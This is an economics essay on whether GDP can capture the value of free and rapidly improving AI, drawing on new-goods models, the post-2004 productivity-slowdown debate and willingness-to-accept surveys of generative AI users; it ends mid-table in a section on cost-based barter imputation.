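Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, show how a valuable invention can lower measured growth. Their economy at first produces only food, whose quantity grows 5% a year, so real GDP grows 5% too. Then someone invents string quartets, which grow 1% a year once they are established. Total satisfaction is the sum of what people get from each:

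U = u(food) + u(quartets)

There is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy apples, or the same performance, in a day. As food becomes abundant, one more unit is worth very little. Quartet performances remain relatively scarce, so they take a growing share of spending and pull real GDP growth down towards 1%.

A simple function of this type is u(c) = c/(1 + c), where c is the quantity of a good and utility can't exceed 1. If people start with 10 units of each good, they spend equally on both at first, and real GDP grows 3% a year. After 50 years they have about 115 units of food and 16 of quartets, quartets take 86% of spending, and growth has fallen to 1.5%. Real GDP has roughly tripled. If nobody had invented quartets, it would have risen more than elevenfold, although people would have been worse off every year.

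Trammell then imagines that the quartets disappear. Real GDP falls as people lose them. The economy ends up with exactly the same food as if quartets had never existed, but its real GDP is lower.

He knows that this sounds odd, because GDP tracks prosperity in real data. Richer countries usually have higher GDP, and so do better years and later decades. But those comparisons don't show which of two possible futures is better. Suppose researchers can raise output per worker by 5% a year if they all work on one product, and by 5%/*n* if they divide their time equally among *n* products. A society that invents more products will be better off but have slower measured growth. Within that society, richer regions and better decades would still have higher GDP.

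The mechanism resembles Baumol's, but people who cite Baumol against predictions of explosive growth usually have in mind work that only humans can do, such as live performance. In Trammell's version, AI could do everything and growth could still be slow because AI kept inventing products that were initially hard to make.

### A world where every product becomes free

Trammell takes this to an extreme in a model where every product eventually becomes free. Products are numbered along a line, and product *n* becomes free at time *n*. Until then, its price equals the time remaining, so a product half a year from becoming free costs 0.5. Each person can get at most one unit of satisfaction from each product and has a fixed budget of 0.25.

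With this budget, people buy only products that are less than a year from becoming free. The table follows one product as the date it becomes free approaches. "Weight" is the product's share of spending relative to the average share for all the products people are buying.

| Time until free | Price | Growth in quantity, per year | Weight | Growth × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 0.5 | 289% | 1.39 | 400% |
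| 0.1 years | 0.1 | 434% | 0.92 | 400% |
| 0.01 years | 0.01 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 400% |

As a product nears the date when its supply becomes unlimited, its quantity grows faster and faster, but its weight in GDP shrinks just enough to offset this. Every product contributes to growth at the same rate, so real GDP grows at a constant 400% a year. The 400% comes from the units Trammell chose, and it matters only that the rate is constant. After ten years, people have an unlimited supply of every product whose date has passed, but real GDP is still growing at the same rate as on the first day.

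Trammell uses books as an analogy. Anyone can open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so its supply is already effectively unlimited. Readers spend their money on new books instead. AI could work the same way if last year's model became free just as paying users moved to this year's model.

He tentatively suggests that something like this has kept growth in the richest countries so steady. Many categories of goods have taken a rising share of spending as they became more abundant, and then a falling share as people came close to having enough. But the exact cancellation in his model depends on the functions he chose. With other functions, measured growth could speed up or slow down, so the model shows only that a constant growth rate is compatible with an explosion in what people can make.

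### Robots that build robots

The best argument against expecting modest growth is that machines able to do everything could also build more of themselves. Suppose each robot produces output worth two robots a year, and the economy devotes half of its output to new robots. The number of robots then doubles every year, even without further technical progress. If each robot also becomes more productive, growth accelerates.

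Biology suggests that the limit is very high. Trammell notes that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, even though each egg must build an octopus alone. Robots could spread the work of building new robots across specialised supply chains. He adds that robots working at 100 times human speed might complete the next thousand years of economic history in ten years.

He finds these arguments powerful but incomplete. Some research has to happen in sequence, so more robots wouldn't always speed it up. The robots might also change what the economy produces. If they introduced new products much faster than humans would have, measured growth could be slower than growth in the number of robots, as it was with the quartets.

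Trammell gives an even chance that GDP growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate. He sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, flight paths for private jets, parts of government or "the human touch", permanently holds back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. If full automation happens without such a bottleneck, his central estimate is a peak growth rate six or seven orders of magnitude above today's. But his middle 50% range runs from one order of magnitude to twelve, which leaves a one in four chance of a peak below ten times today's rate. The combined probability is 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3), or 1/2.

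These are one economist's judgements, and they span eleven orders of magnitude, which effectively means nobody knows. But they do undermine any definition of an AI takeoff based on a growth rate alone. A tenfold increase in the growth rate would still mean roughly 20% a year in a country that now grows at 2%. Some of the bottlenecks Trammell lists also depend partly on what people are allowed to sell. He points out that if governments banned the renting of beaches, beaches would drop out of GDP and measured growth could explode again, though the ban would make nobody better off.

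### What better surveys could repair

Trammell separates this deeper flaw from problems that better data could fix, such as statisticians collecting prices only at intervals. In the earlier example with *s* at 1, a tenfold fall in the price of AI should add 26% to real consumption. If the whole fall happened between two annual readings, the Fisher formula would give an increase of about 45%, overstating AI's importance. More frequent readings would remove most of this error.

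Surveys could also help with products that start out free, by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up, as the proposed measure GDP-B does. In principle, similar methods could value home cooking, leisure, health or better weather. Trammell thinks a perfect survey would solve the problem of new goods if everyone had the same homothetic preferences. Otherwise, the survey values would be accurate, but the index calculated from them would still depend on the order of events.

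Household budget data can solve part of the remaining problem. *Consumer Welfare Under Individual Heterogeneity* (2023) separates errors caused by budget shares changing with income from errors caused by differences in taste. Modeling a single average consumer whose budget shares change with income comes much closer to the estimate that accounts for both than modeling people with varied tastes whose shares stay fixed as income changes. This is encouraging because statisticians can observe how budgets vary with income, while individual tastes are harder to measure.

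With enough information of this kind, an agency could calculate a Konüs index. It would choose one set of prices and estimate how much money people would need, at those prices, to be as well off as they were in each year. The result would depend on which prices the agency chose, but not on the order in which inventions arrived. Old prices can give absurd results. Trammell warns against simply valuing future output at today's prices, because if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, the economy would appear to have grown enormously when people had only gained a lot of free orange juice.

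New goods make it even harder to choose which period's prices to use. In the food and quartets economy, people with plenty of both are happier than any amount of food alone could make them. At prices from before quartets existed, no finite sum of money would compensate people for losing quartets, so their measured gain would be infinite. At later prices, the gain is finite. Both answers are correct, and even a survey that measured everyone's preferences perfectly would not change that.

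## What earlier technologies showed about hidden growth

US labour productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. During the later period, Americans bought smartphones and started using free services such as Facebook, YouTube and Google Maps. Some economists and many people in Silicon Valley suspected that the slowdown was largely an illusion because official figures were missing productivity growth. This is the closest historical parallel to the idea that free AI products could produce growth that national accounts miss.

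Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much growth would have to be hidden to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, output in 2015 would have been 19% higher for the same hours of work. The missing output would be $2.6 trillion to $3.8 trillion a year, depending on how much of the economy that percentage applies to. Syverson settled on $3 trillion, or $9,300 per American.

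People already got a great deal of unmeasured value from products in 2004, but only growth in that value after 2004 could help explain the slowdown. To explain the whole slowdown, unmeasured value would have to have grown by $9,300 per person in eleven years.

### Why a constant error hides nothing

The relationship is simple:

true growth = measured growth + growth that statisticians miss

Suppose statisticians miss one percentage point of growth every year. If true growth falls from 4% to 2%, they report a fall from 3% to 1%. Both reported figures are too low, but the size of the slowdown is right. Likewise, statisticians would fail to notice an acceleration only if the amount of growth they missed was rising at the same time.

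That condition is hard to meet. For a one-point acceleration in growth to stay hidden in a $30 trillion economy, unmeasured output has to exceed what it would otherwise have been by about $300 billion in the first year, $600 billion in the second, and roughly $3 trillion by the tenth.

There is good evidence that the error is large. US companies introduced mobile phones in 1983, and Americans had about 55 million of them by the end of 1997, but government statisticians didn't add them to the consumer price index until 1998. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated the effect of this delay in a study that the US National Bureau of Economic Research summarised in *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward*. The official index showed the price of telecommunications services rising by 1.02% a year from 1988, but Hausman found that it fell by 1.28% a year when mobile phones were included, a difference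 of 2.3 percentage points. He later lowered his estimate of the error to between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Telephone services made up only about 2.3% of the whole index, so even his original estimate implies an error of just 0.05 points a year in overall inflation.

William Nordhaus found a much longer-lasting error in the measured price of light. Conventional indexes followed the prices of things people bought to light their homes, such as candles, lamps and fuel. Nordhaus instead estimated the price of a given amount of light. That price had fallen enormously since 1800, as each new kind of lamp gave more light for the same energy.

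Statisticians also miss growth when new producers drive out old ones. Suppose a café closes and a better one opens nearby, charging the same $5 for lunch. The old café's price disappears from the sample, and statisticians typically fill the gap with the average price rise at the cafés that survived. Customers are getting a better lunch for their $5, but the index doesn't reflect it. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) estimated the size of this error from market shares, since surviving businesses should lose customers to newcomers that offer better value. Using US census data on businesses from 1983 to 2013, it found that official figures missed about half a percentage point of growth a year, mostly from hotels and restaurants.

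An error of half a percentage point a year is large, because it compounds to 16% over the thirty years. But Aghion and colleagues also found that the error didn't grow much after 2005, so it explains little of the slowdown.

On the other side of the debate, the economist Martin Feldstein wrote in 2017 that official data "provide at best a lower bound on the true real growth rate" (quoted by the economist Sichel). He may well have been right, but his claim is about the level of growth and would be just as true if the slowdown was real.

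### Correcting the price of computers

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) made the most careful attempt to determine whether the error had grown, in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* They replaced official prices for computers and communications equipment with prices from detailed research studies, using the same approach for the periods before and after 2004. They also made rougher corrections for software and specialised equipment, such as medical scanners, and counted more kinds of spending as investment, including staff training, branding and reorganisation.

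| Annual growth in US labour productivity | 1978–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown after 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 1.50% | 3.26% | 1.44% | 1.82 points |
| With corrected prices for computers and communications equipment | 1.62% | 3.53% | 1.57% | 1.96 points |
| Also with corrected prices for software and specialised equipment | 1.71% | 3.64% | 1.63% | 2.01 points |
| Also with more kinds of investment | 1.80% | 3.75% | 1.62% | 2.13 points |

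Growth in each corrected row is higher than the published figures in all three periods, but the difference is largest for 1995 to 2004, so the corrections make the slowdown larger.

This is surprising because computer prices were being measured less accurately than before. Between 1995 and 2004, the official price of computers fell 8 points a year more slowly than the corrected price. After 2004, the gap was 12 points a year. From 2010, the official price of personal computers moved almost exactly in line with the average price that businesses paid, as if the machines had stopped improving.

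The growing error in prices distorted GDP less because the United States was making fewer computers. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. If an imported laptop is better than statisticians realise, they understate both American investment and American imports, and the two errors cancel out in GDP.

A similar cancellation applies to microprocessors. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated microprocessor prices using scores on performance tests, rather than technical features such as clock speed, as is usual. Between 2000 and 2013, prices adjusted for test scores fell over 20 percentage points a year faster than prices adjusted for technical features. But microprocessors are intermediate products. If statisticians understate a chip factory's output, they also understate the inputs computer makers use, so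 the error affects GDP only through exports and imports, which were roughly in balance.

Byrne and colleagues also tested an assumption that favors the hidden-growth theory. They assumed that software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than reported, but only after 2004. This added just 0.1 points to productivity growth. Accounting for better internet connections, online shopping, fracking and offshoring shrank the slowdown by about 0.2 points in total, less than the 0.3 points that the corrections in the table had added to it. The investment corrections affected TFP even less, because better equipment counts as more input as well as more output.

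Their data also show a slowdown in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, such as manufacturing, utilities, and wholesale and retail trade, and mismeasured apps can't easily explain that slowdown.

In the table, published productivity growth rose by 1.76 points after 1995, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet. With all the table's corrections, it rose by 1.95 points. The official figures therefore captured about nine-tenths of the acceleration, even though they measured computers badly. However, businesses paid for those computers, so the episode is much weaker evidence about free products.

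### The value of free internet services

Byrne and colleagues think that most of the benefit of free services doesn't belong in GDP. A family that buys a football and plays with it in the park adds only the price of the football to GDP. Watching free videos is similar, because it mainly uses the viewer's own time. By the estimate they use, the benefit is also too small to make up for the slowdown, even if it were counted. It adds the equivalent of about 0.3% of GDP to people's well-being each year, against a slowdown of about 1.75 points.

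Syverson approaches the same question through internet access. Most of the free products in question need an internet connection, so the amount people would pay for the connection beyond its price, known as consumer surplus, should include the value of those products. He took estimates of this surplus from four studies of broadband and scaled them up to 2015, which gave $17 billion to $132 billion a year, or less than 5% of the missing $3 trillion.

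These estimates are probably too low. At least two of the studies measured the gain from switching from dial-up to broadband, which leaves out the value of anything people could already do on a slow connection. Syverson's largest estimate, $863 billion of extra surplus since 2004, comes from valuing the time people spend online. He made generous assumptions, such as counting every leisure hour as worth an average after-tax wage, but the result is still less than a third of the amount needed for the theory to hold.

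He adds that the same method could have found huge hidden gains from television in the 1950s and 1960s, when measured productivity was growing quickly. If statisticians missed the benefits of television then and of the internet later, correcting both might not change the slowdown much.

### Other places where hidden growth should have left traces

If digital products were causing the error, countries that used or produced more digital technology should have had larger productivity slowdowns. Syverson looked for this pattern in data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Productivity growth had slowed in 29 of 30 countries, all but Spain, by an average of 1.2 percentage points a year. The size of the slowdown had almost no relationship with the share of households that had broadband in 2007. Its relationship with the share of output that came from digital industries was weak, and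 shrank by more than half when he left out Ireland.

The broadband comparison covers only 25 countries, which makes the test less decisive. Within its margin of error, a country with 40 percentage points more broadband access could have had a slowdown about 0.7 points larger or smaller. The test would also miss a measurement error that was the same size in every country, which is possible because people in all of them could use Google.

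Syverson's calculation for the digital industries themselves is harder to rebut. He defined them broadly to include electronics, software, film, broadcasting, telecommunications and computer services. Their real output grew by 70% between 2004 and 2015, according to official figures. It would have had to grow by 440% for them to have produced the missing $3 trillion as well. In his 2016 working paper of the same name, Syverson makes the same point with prices, using a slightly smaller total for the missing output. The prices of these industries' products would have had to fall by 9.3% a year, rather than the 1.4% shown in the official index.

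He also compared total income with total spending in the national accounts, which should be equal but come from different data. Since 2004, measured income had exceeded measured spending by an average of 0.4% of GDP. The gap had already opened in 1998, when productivity was booming, and the growth in income came from profits, while labour's share fell. Both facts weaken one possible explanation for the gap, that companies were paying workers to make products they then gave away.

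This last test is weak regardless of how the gap moved, because giving products away shouldn't create a gap. As with a chatbot's free tier, what a company spends on a free app lowers its profits by as much as it raises other people's incomes.

The case against hidden growth after 2004 is strong, although the individual tests have flaws. When economists correct the figures where they have detailed data, the productivity slowdown gets larger. The benefits of free services look several times too small to explain the slowdown, even on generous assumptions.

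### Whether AI removes the human bottleneck

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, accept this conclusion about the past and don't claim that AI is distorting the headline figures much today, but they argue that AI could eventually be different. A free video is worth nothing until someone watches it, and faster chips mostly made human workers more productive. Limited human time and attention constrained the gains from both, which kept the errors in GDP small. AI could replace human labour, so its output might grow as fast as developers can add computing power and improve their models.

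For this to cause rapid growth, AI systems would have to do whole jobs with little supervision, including physical jobs once robots are good enough. Growth would also have to avoid other bottlenecks, such as the essential tasks that Jones and Tonetti call weak links. For the growth to be hidden, much of the extra output would have to be free or sold at prices that statisticians misread.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because most of the labour that AI would replace produces things people pay for. A translation agency that replaces its translators with AI still sells translations, and GDP gains whatever the translators produce in their next jobs. If competition lowers the price of translations, the deflator falls too, as it did for wedding photography. Free internet services were hard to count because they mostly filled people's leisure time, which GDP covers less well than paid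 work.

Korinek and McKelvey largely concede this. They expect that once AI competes with human workers, developers will compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI, as they do today. AI prices might then fall more slowly, and growth in AI output could pass "much more directly" into GDP. Competition between developers could still push prices down towards the cost of computing, however much a human would have charged. Either way, the argument that AI removes the human bottleneck gives more reason to expect a boom in GDP than a boom left out of it.

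They add the condition "if measured correctly", and the earlier studies suggest where measurement could fail. The missing growth that Aghion and colleagues found depends on how fast new producers replace old ones. If newcomers take over 10% of spending each year and offer 5% better value than the surviving producers, statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth. If AI start-ups took over 30% of spending each year and offered 20% better value, statisticians would miss 6 points. The error stayed fairly steady as the internet spread, but it might not during a much faster upheaval.

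The reassuring result for computers also depended on American production shrinking as the price error grew. US spending on AI, by contrast, is rising fast, and Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94% a year, far above the 9.3% in Syverson's calculation. Much of the price error should still cancel out, as it did for microprocessors, because firms use AI to make other things, but it wouldn't for household subscriptions, exports or investment in new models.

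The bottleneck argument and the problem of free products both apply to unpaid work. American adults and older teenagers spend only 24% of their waking hours at paid work, according to the time-use survey that Byrne and colleagues cite. If free AI took over the planning, paperwork and tutoring that families now do themselves, it would replace labour that never had a price. Washing machines and other household appliances also replaced unpaid labour in the twentieth century, and part of the benefit reached GDP because many women used the time they saved to take paid jobs. If AI could also do the paid jobs people might take with the time they saved, families would still gain the free time, but much less of the benefit would reach GDP.

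## Asking people what free AI is worth to them

Economists can value a free service by asking users the smallest amount of money they would accept to give it up. This amount is called willingness to accept, or WTA. It is usually higher than what the same person would pay to get the service, partly because nobody can pay more than they have. Economists prefer WTA for chatbots because users already have them. A subscriber who gives up a chatbot also stops paying for it, so WTA measures consumer surplus, the value beyond the price.

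### From yes-or-no answers to an average

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Because the offers were random, the share of people refusing each amount traces out a demand curve.

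Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* reports an earlier survey in which users were offered money to give up AI. It gives the share who preferred to keep AI at each offer, which shows how refusals are used to calculate an average value.

| Offer for one month | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who refused | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

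About half of users refused $3, so the median WTA is roughly $3. The mean is the area under the curve. For instance, about 28% of users still refused between $55 and $150, which adds 28% of $95, or about $27, to the mean. Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area up to $400 gives $98, the mean that Collis reports. Without assuming straight lines between the points, we can conclude only that the mean, with valuations capped at $400, is between about $75 and $121.

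The 2026 study fits a smooth curve instead:

share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × ln p))

The median is the offer that half of users would accept, which is e^(−a/b). The mean is the area under the curve that shows the share of users refusing each offer, from zero to $500.

### Turning the answers into growth

GDP-B adds such benefits to GDP. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, in *GDP-B*, calculate it in two ways. The simpler one starts with *m*, the extra money people would need to be as well off without the free product:

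total income = nominal GDP + m

GDP-B growth = growth in total income, adjusted by the GDP deflator

Facebook did not exist in 2003, so *m* was zero. In 2016 and 2017 the researchers ran a choice experiment with 2,885 American users, whose median WTA was $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. Multiplying by 202 million users gives an *m* of $102 billion for 2017. Adding it raises growth between 2003 and 2017 by 0.68 percentage points in total, or 0.05 points a year. *m* measures the loss of the whole service, so it can be large even though one more minute on Facebook may be worth nothing to someone who has had enough of it.

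The second method supplies the price that an index lacks for the year before a product appeared. Economists use the reservation price, which is just high enough that a buyer would want none of the product. Facebook's arrival then counts as a fall from that price to its 2017 value:

addition to growth = (r − w) × N ÷ (G × (1 + P))

Here *r* is the yearly reservation price in 2017 dollars ($2,798), *w* is the yearly WTA ($506) and *N* is the number of users. *G* is GDP in 2003, converted to 2017 dollars using consumer prices ($14.96 trillion), and *P* is the rise in the GDP deflator relative to consumer prices (1.008). Since *P* is close to 1, the formula roughly halves the price fall, which gives the triangle economists draw for consumer surplus. The result is 1.54 points over the period, or 0.11 points a year.

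Nobody can observe *r*, so the researchers estimated it by fitting a straight line to the answers to offers between $10 and $100 and extending it to the point where no one would refuse. But more than a fifth of users had refused $1,000 a month. Including the $1 and $1,000 offers in the fit raises *r* almost fourfold, and the formula then gives nearly 0.5 points a year. A rule of thumb that sets *r* at twice the median WTA gives 0.02. The published range of 0.05 to 0.11 is therefore much narrower than the real uncertainty. Even if people answered perfectly, Trammell's objection about the order of inventions would still apply.

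Participants' choices in the Facebook experiment could have real consequences. Researchers carried out the choice of one participant in every 200, and paid those who gave up Facebook only after confirming that they had stayed off it for 30 days.

A second experiment, on smartphone cameras, also enforced the choice. The researchers asked 213 students at a Dutch university for the smallest sum they would take to go without their cameras for a month, then drew a price at random. If the price was higher than the student's figure, the student would receive that price and give up the camera, so exaggerating could lose the student a good deal but couldn't raise the payment. The result was binding for one student in 50, and the researchers covered the lenses of those who gave up their cameras with signed tape that broke if peeled off. The median WTA was an estimated €68 a month, with a plausible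 range of €34 to €137.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2022), in *GDP-B*, calculated that cameras added 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth in the Netherlands. That figure still circulates, but it appears to be an arithmetic error that compares a full year's value of the cameras with a single quarter's GDP. A later manuscript keeps 0.63 in its abstract but recalculates the contribution as 0.21 in the text, where it multiplies the monthly value by four to get a quarterly one. Multiplying by three, the number of months in a quarter, gives about 0.16. The abstract of the published *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) gives no growth figures.

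### What users said about AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 1,491 generative AI users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, counting only those who passed their quality checks. They recruited both samples online to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
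| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve. The study gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in its table but $2.27 elsewhere, so the median rose either 3.4-fold or fivefold.

The starting date is also unclear. Collis attributes a $98 mean to a survey of 2,000 people at the end of 2024 that used the $1 to $400 offers shown earlier. His figures also imply a median close to $3.39, so the two descriptions may refer to the same data. If so, the growth took longer than the table suggests. Collis and Brynjolfsson had previously estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, using the same $98 but only 82 million users. They compare this with about $7 billion of US revenue from generative AI at four large developers, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's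 *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

Between the two surveys in the table, surplus rose by $56 billion, or 0.19% of the "$30 trillion U.S. economy" (Axios, 2026). Adding this increase to GDP would raise growth by about 0.2 percentage points, which is noticeable but well within normal year-to-year variation.

The result also depends on using the mean. For Facebook, the researchers used the median to limit the effect of extreme answers. Multiplying the AI medians by the number of users gives $4 billion in 2025 and $16 billion in 2026, an increase equal to only 0.04% of GDP. The mean is the right choice in principle, because the total is the sum of what everyone would need in compensation, but it makes the total very sensitive to the few people who would need a lot.

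The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* adds a survey of 2,000 users from July 2026, which puts the surplus at $183 billion. This is $67 billion more than a year earlier, an increase equal to 0.22% of GDP. All the growth since March came from more users, as the average value per user fell slightly. Part of the apparent increase in users could come from a change of method, because the lab now estimates the number of users from surveys, whereas the earlier study took adoption rates from separate research.

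### How much rests on the keenest users

In March 2026, 12% of users refused $500. If each is counted at $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean. Seven offers were spread across 1,908 people, so only about 270 would have seen the $500 one. About 33 refusals therefore account for nearly half of the $172 billion. In a group that small, the 12% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which could move the mean by about $20 a month. Fitting a curve to all seven offers should reduce this error, but the mean rose only $26.50 from 2025.

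Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 cap conservative, because some people would hold out for more. That is true, but the cap also largely determines the answer. The published mean and median imply that *b* in the fitted curve is about 0.41. Whenever *b* is 1 or less, the area under the curve keeps growing without limit as the cap rises, so the curve has no finite mean. These are the results with the same curve and different caps:

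| Cap on monthly WTA | Mean WTA | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The curve also fits poorly in the range that most affects the total. It implies that between 17% and 18% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did.

There are also reasons to doubt the low valuations. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson 2025), a conference presentation, reports a median of $25 a month for access to ChatGPT, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025. Yet a small survey from December 2024 found a median of $0.52 for all AI tools, and the 2025 median was about $3. Losing every AI tool can't be a smaller loss than losing one. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that users would pay $11.20 a month just to stop human reviewers reading their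 conversations, which is about as much as the median user in March 2026 wanted for giving up AI altogether. These studies asked different people different questions, but valuations of something real should agree more closely.

Comparisons with market data are a little more encouraging. *LifeVal* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI help with everyday tasks, then compared how the tasks ranked with household spending, wages in related occupations and how people feel during each activity. The match was only moderate (an R² of about 0.4). Some mismatch is reasonable, since people may badly want help with their finances without spending much on it now.

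### Hypothetical offers

Respondents to the AI surveys didn't have to give anything up, so they may have answered carelessly, or as they would like to see themselves. Collis reports that enforced valuations of Facebook are 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones, which suggests that the AI figures are too low. But *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022) found the opposite pattern for slower devices. People wanted $11.32 a day to put up with a slowdown in a hypothetical survey, but $2.27 when the slowdown was real. Applying these two ratios to the $172 billion gives a range of $34 billion to $600 billion.

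Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the bias is probably similar in each survey, which would make changes more reliable than levels. The percentage increase would then be roughly right, but the dollar increase could still be wrong. If every answer is five times too high, the $56 billion increase is really about $11 billion.

A month without AI would be hard to enforce. Facebook shows when someone was last online, but a researcher would have to watch dozens of chatbots, along with the AI built into phones, office software and search engines. Researchers could sell access instead. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models, and they could buy one at cost if they bid enough. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, but it measures the value of one more assistant to someone who may already have several.

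A better option might be to rank AI against services whose value researchers have already tested. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have done this for ten popular digital products in 13 countries. They first paid about 400 people to deactivate their Facebook accounts, and enforced the deactivation. They then asked people which products on a short list they valued most and least, and used the Facebook result to convert the rankings into dollars. Adding AI to the list would at least tie its estimated value to a choice that people had to carry out. Economists who distrust all such answers can instead estimate what free AI costs to provide.

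### Work, substitutes and other people's access

Almost half of the users in the March 2026 survey used AI for their jobs, and the survey question covered all their uses at once. Suppose a freelance designer refuses $500 to give up AI for a month because she would lose $600 of work. The extra designs she sells are already in GDP, or in the output of the firms that buy them, so adding her $600 to GDP would count the same gain twice. In the study, using AI for work raises the median valuation by about $9 a month, other things being equal, but the results don't separate the value of AI at work from its value at home.

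Substitutes create a different problem. The survey asks about all AI tools, so people can't answer as if they would switch from ChatGPT to Gemini, but they could still use ordinary search engines, read books or ask a knowledgeable friend. Suppose a search engine alone is worth $40 a month to someone, AI alone is worth $30, and the two together are worth $50 because they do many of the same things. When AI arrives, this person gains $10. The survey measures this gain correctly, because the person's WTA for giving up AI while keeping search is also $10.

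Adding up the values of several products, as GDP-B is meant to do, can mislead when the products are substitutes. Once AI is available, this person values keeping the search engine at only $20 and keeping AI at $10. The total falls from $40 before AI to $30, although the person is $10 better off. Brynjolfsson's estimate that 24 categories of digital products generate $900 a month in surplus allows for substitution within each category but not between categories.

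A 2025 blog post, *Accounting for free goods in GDP*, objects that GDP-B includes only selected products and so misses any that people now value less. The objection is correct when a product itself gets worse, for instance if an online forum empties because its members now ask chatbots. But if a search engine loses value only because people use AI for some of the same tasks, subtracting that loss would understate the gain. To get the total right, researchers would have to ask people about losing bundles of products at once.

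The survey also asks what one person would want for losing AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might demand a lot because she would fall behind her classmates, but if the whole class lost AI, nobody would fall behind. Adding up individual answers therefore overstates the value of AI used to compete. It also understates AI's value in other ways, because someone who gives up chatbots for a month still benefits from a doctor's AI tools and from goods that firms make more cheaply with AI. Those benefits would disappear if everyone lost access.

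People can also put off a difficult letter or a coding project for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month. When asked hypothetically about Facebook, however, people valued a year at only about ten times as much as a month.

### Whether value follows capability

Between March and July 2026, developers released considerably stronger models, yet the average value per user fell slightly. At the growth rate that Korinek and McKelvey estimate, the quality-adjusted quantity of AI would have nearly tripled in those four months. From July 2025 to March 2026, mean WTA did rise, by 27%, but the quantity of AI would have grown more than sevenfold.

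The recent fall could be noise, or the mix of people using AI could have changed. If 115 million people value AI at $124.50 a month and 8 million newcomers value it at $50, the average drops to about $120 even though nobody values it less than before. People who hadn't started using a free and famous product by early 2026 probably had less use for it than those who had.

But better models might do little for the typical user. In the March survey, 83% used AI to find information and just over half used it for writing or practical guidance. A model that can do original mathematics may not give noticeably better cooking advice. Three-quarters of respondents had no paid subscription, so many may rarely have used the strongest models. Frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, adding about $37 a month to the median, which suggests that AI's value to people depends heavily on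 how much of their lives they have arranged around it.

The value people place on free AI can take time to reflect improvements in its capabilities. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe a common sequence for technologies with many uses. Capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt widely, and finally productivity and employment respond. Household use could follow a similar course. The value per user might jump when AI becomes reliable enough to take over a whole chore, such as dealing with an insurer, even if the models improved steadily. A flat survey result would therefore be weak evidence that capability had stalled, and a rising one could mean that people had found more uses for existing models.

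The largest benefits of very capable AI might never appear in these answers. If AI helps researchers find a cure for a disease, patients benefit whether or not they have used a chatbot, and giving up chatbots for a month wouldn't take the cure away. A user whose life was saved by the cure could therefore truthfully accept $5 to go without AI for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list changes in the rate of scientific discovery among the effects they leave out, along with producers' gains and possible harms such as digital addiction and loss of expertise.

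## Estimating free AI from the cost and volume of its production

A developer that offers a chatbot for free still pays for chips, electricity and staff, and those costs leave records even when there are no sales. Two studies from June 2026 use such records to estimate AI output, and their headline results appear to conflict. *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) found that counting free content would have added 0.22 percentage points a year to US growth between 2022 and 2025. Korinek and McKelvey found that US output of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% in each of 2024 and 2025.

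Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a contribution to the growth of the whole economy, while the second is the growth rate of a sector less than 1% as large. The rest comes from what each study counts and how it measures price.

### Paying with attention

National accountants already put a cash value on barter and on goods that workers receive as part of their pay. Nakamura and colleagues, two of whom work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), apply the same idea to free content. Their barter imputation treats people as receiving a free service in exchange for looking at advertisements or giving up personal data, and values the service at what it cost to provide.

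If a shoe company spends $5 on chatbot advertisements for every $100 pair of shoes it sells, the amount the imputation adds to GDP depends on who uses the chatbot.

| | Official accounts | Barter, user at home | Barter, user at work |
|---|---|---|---|
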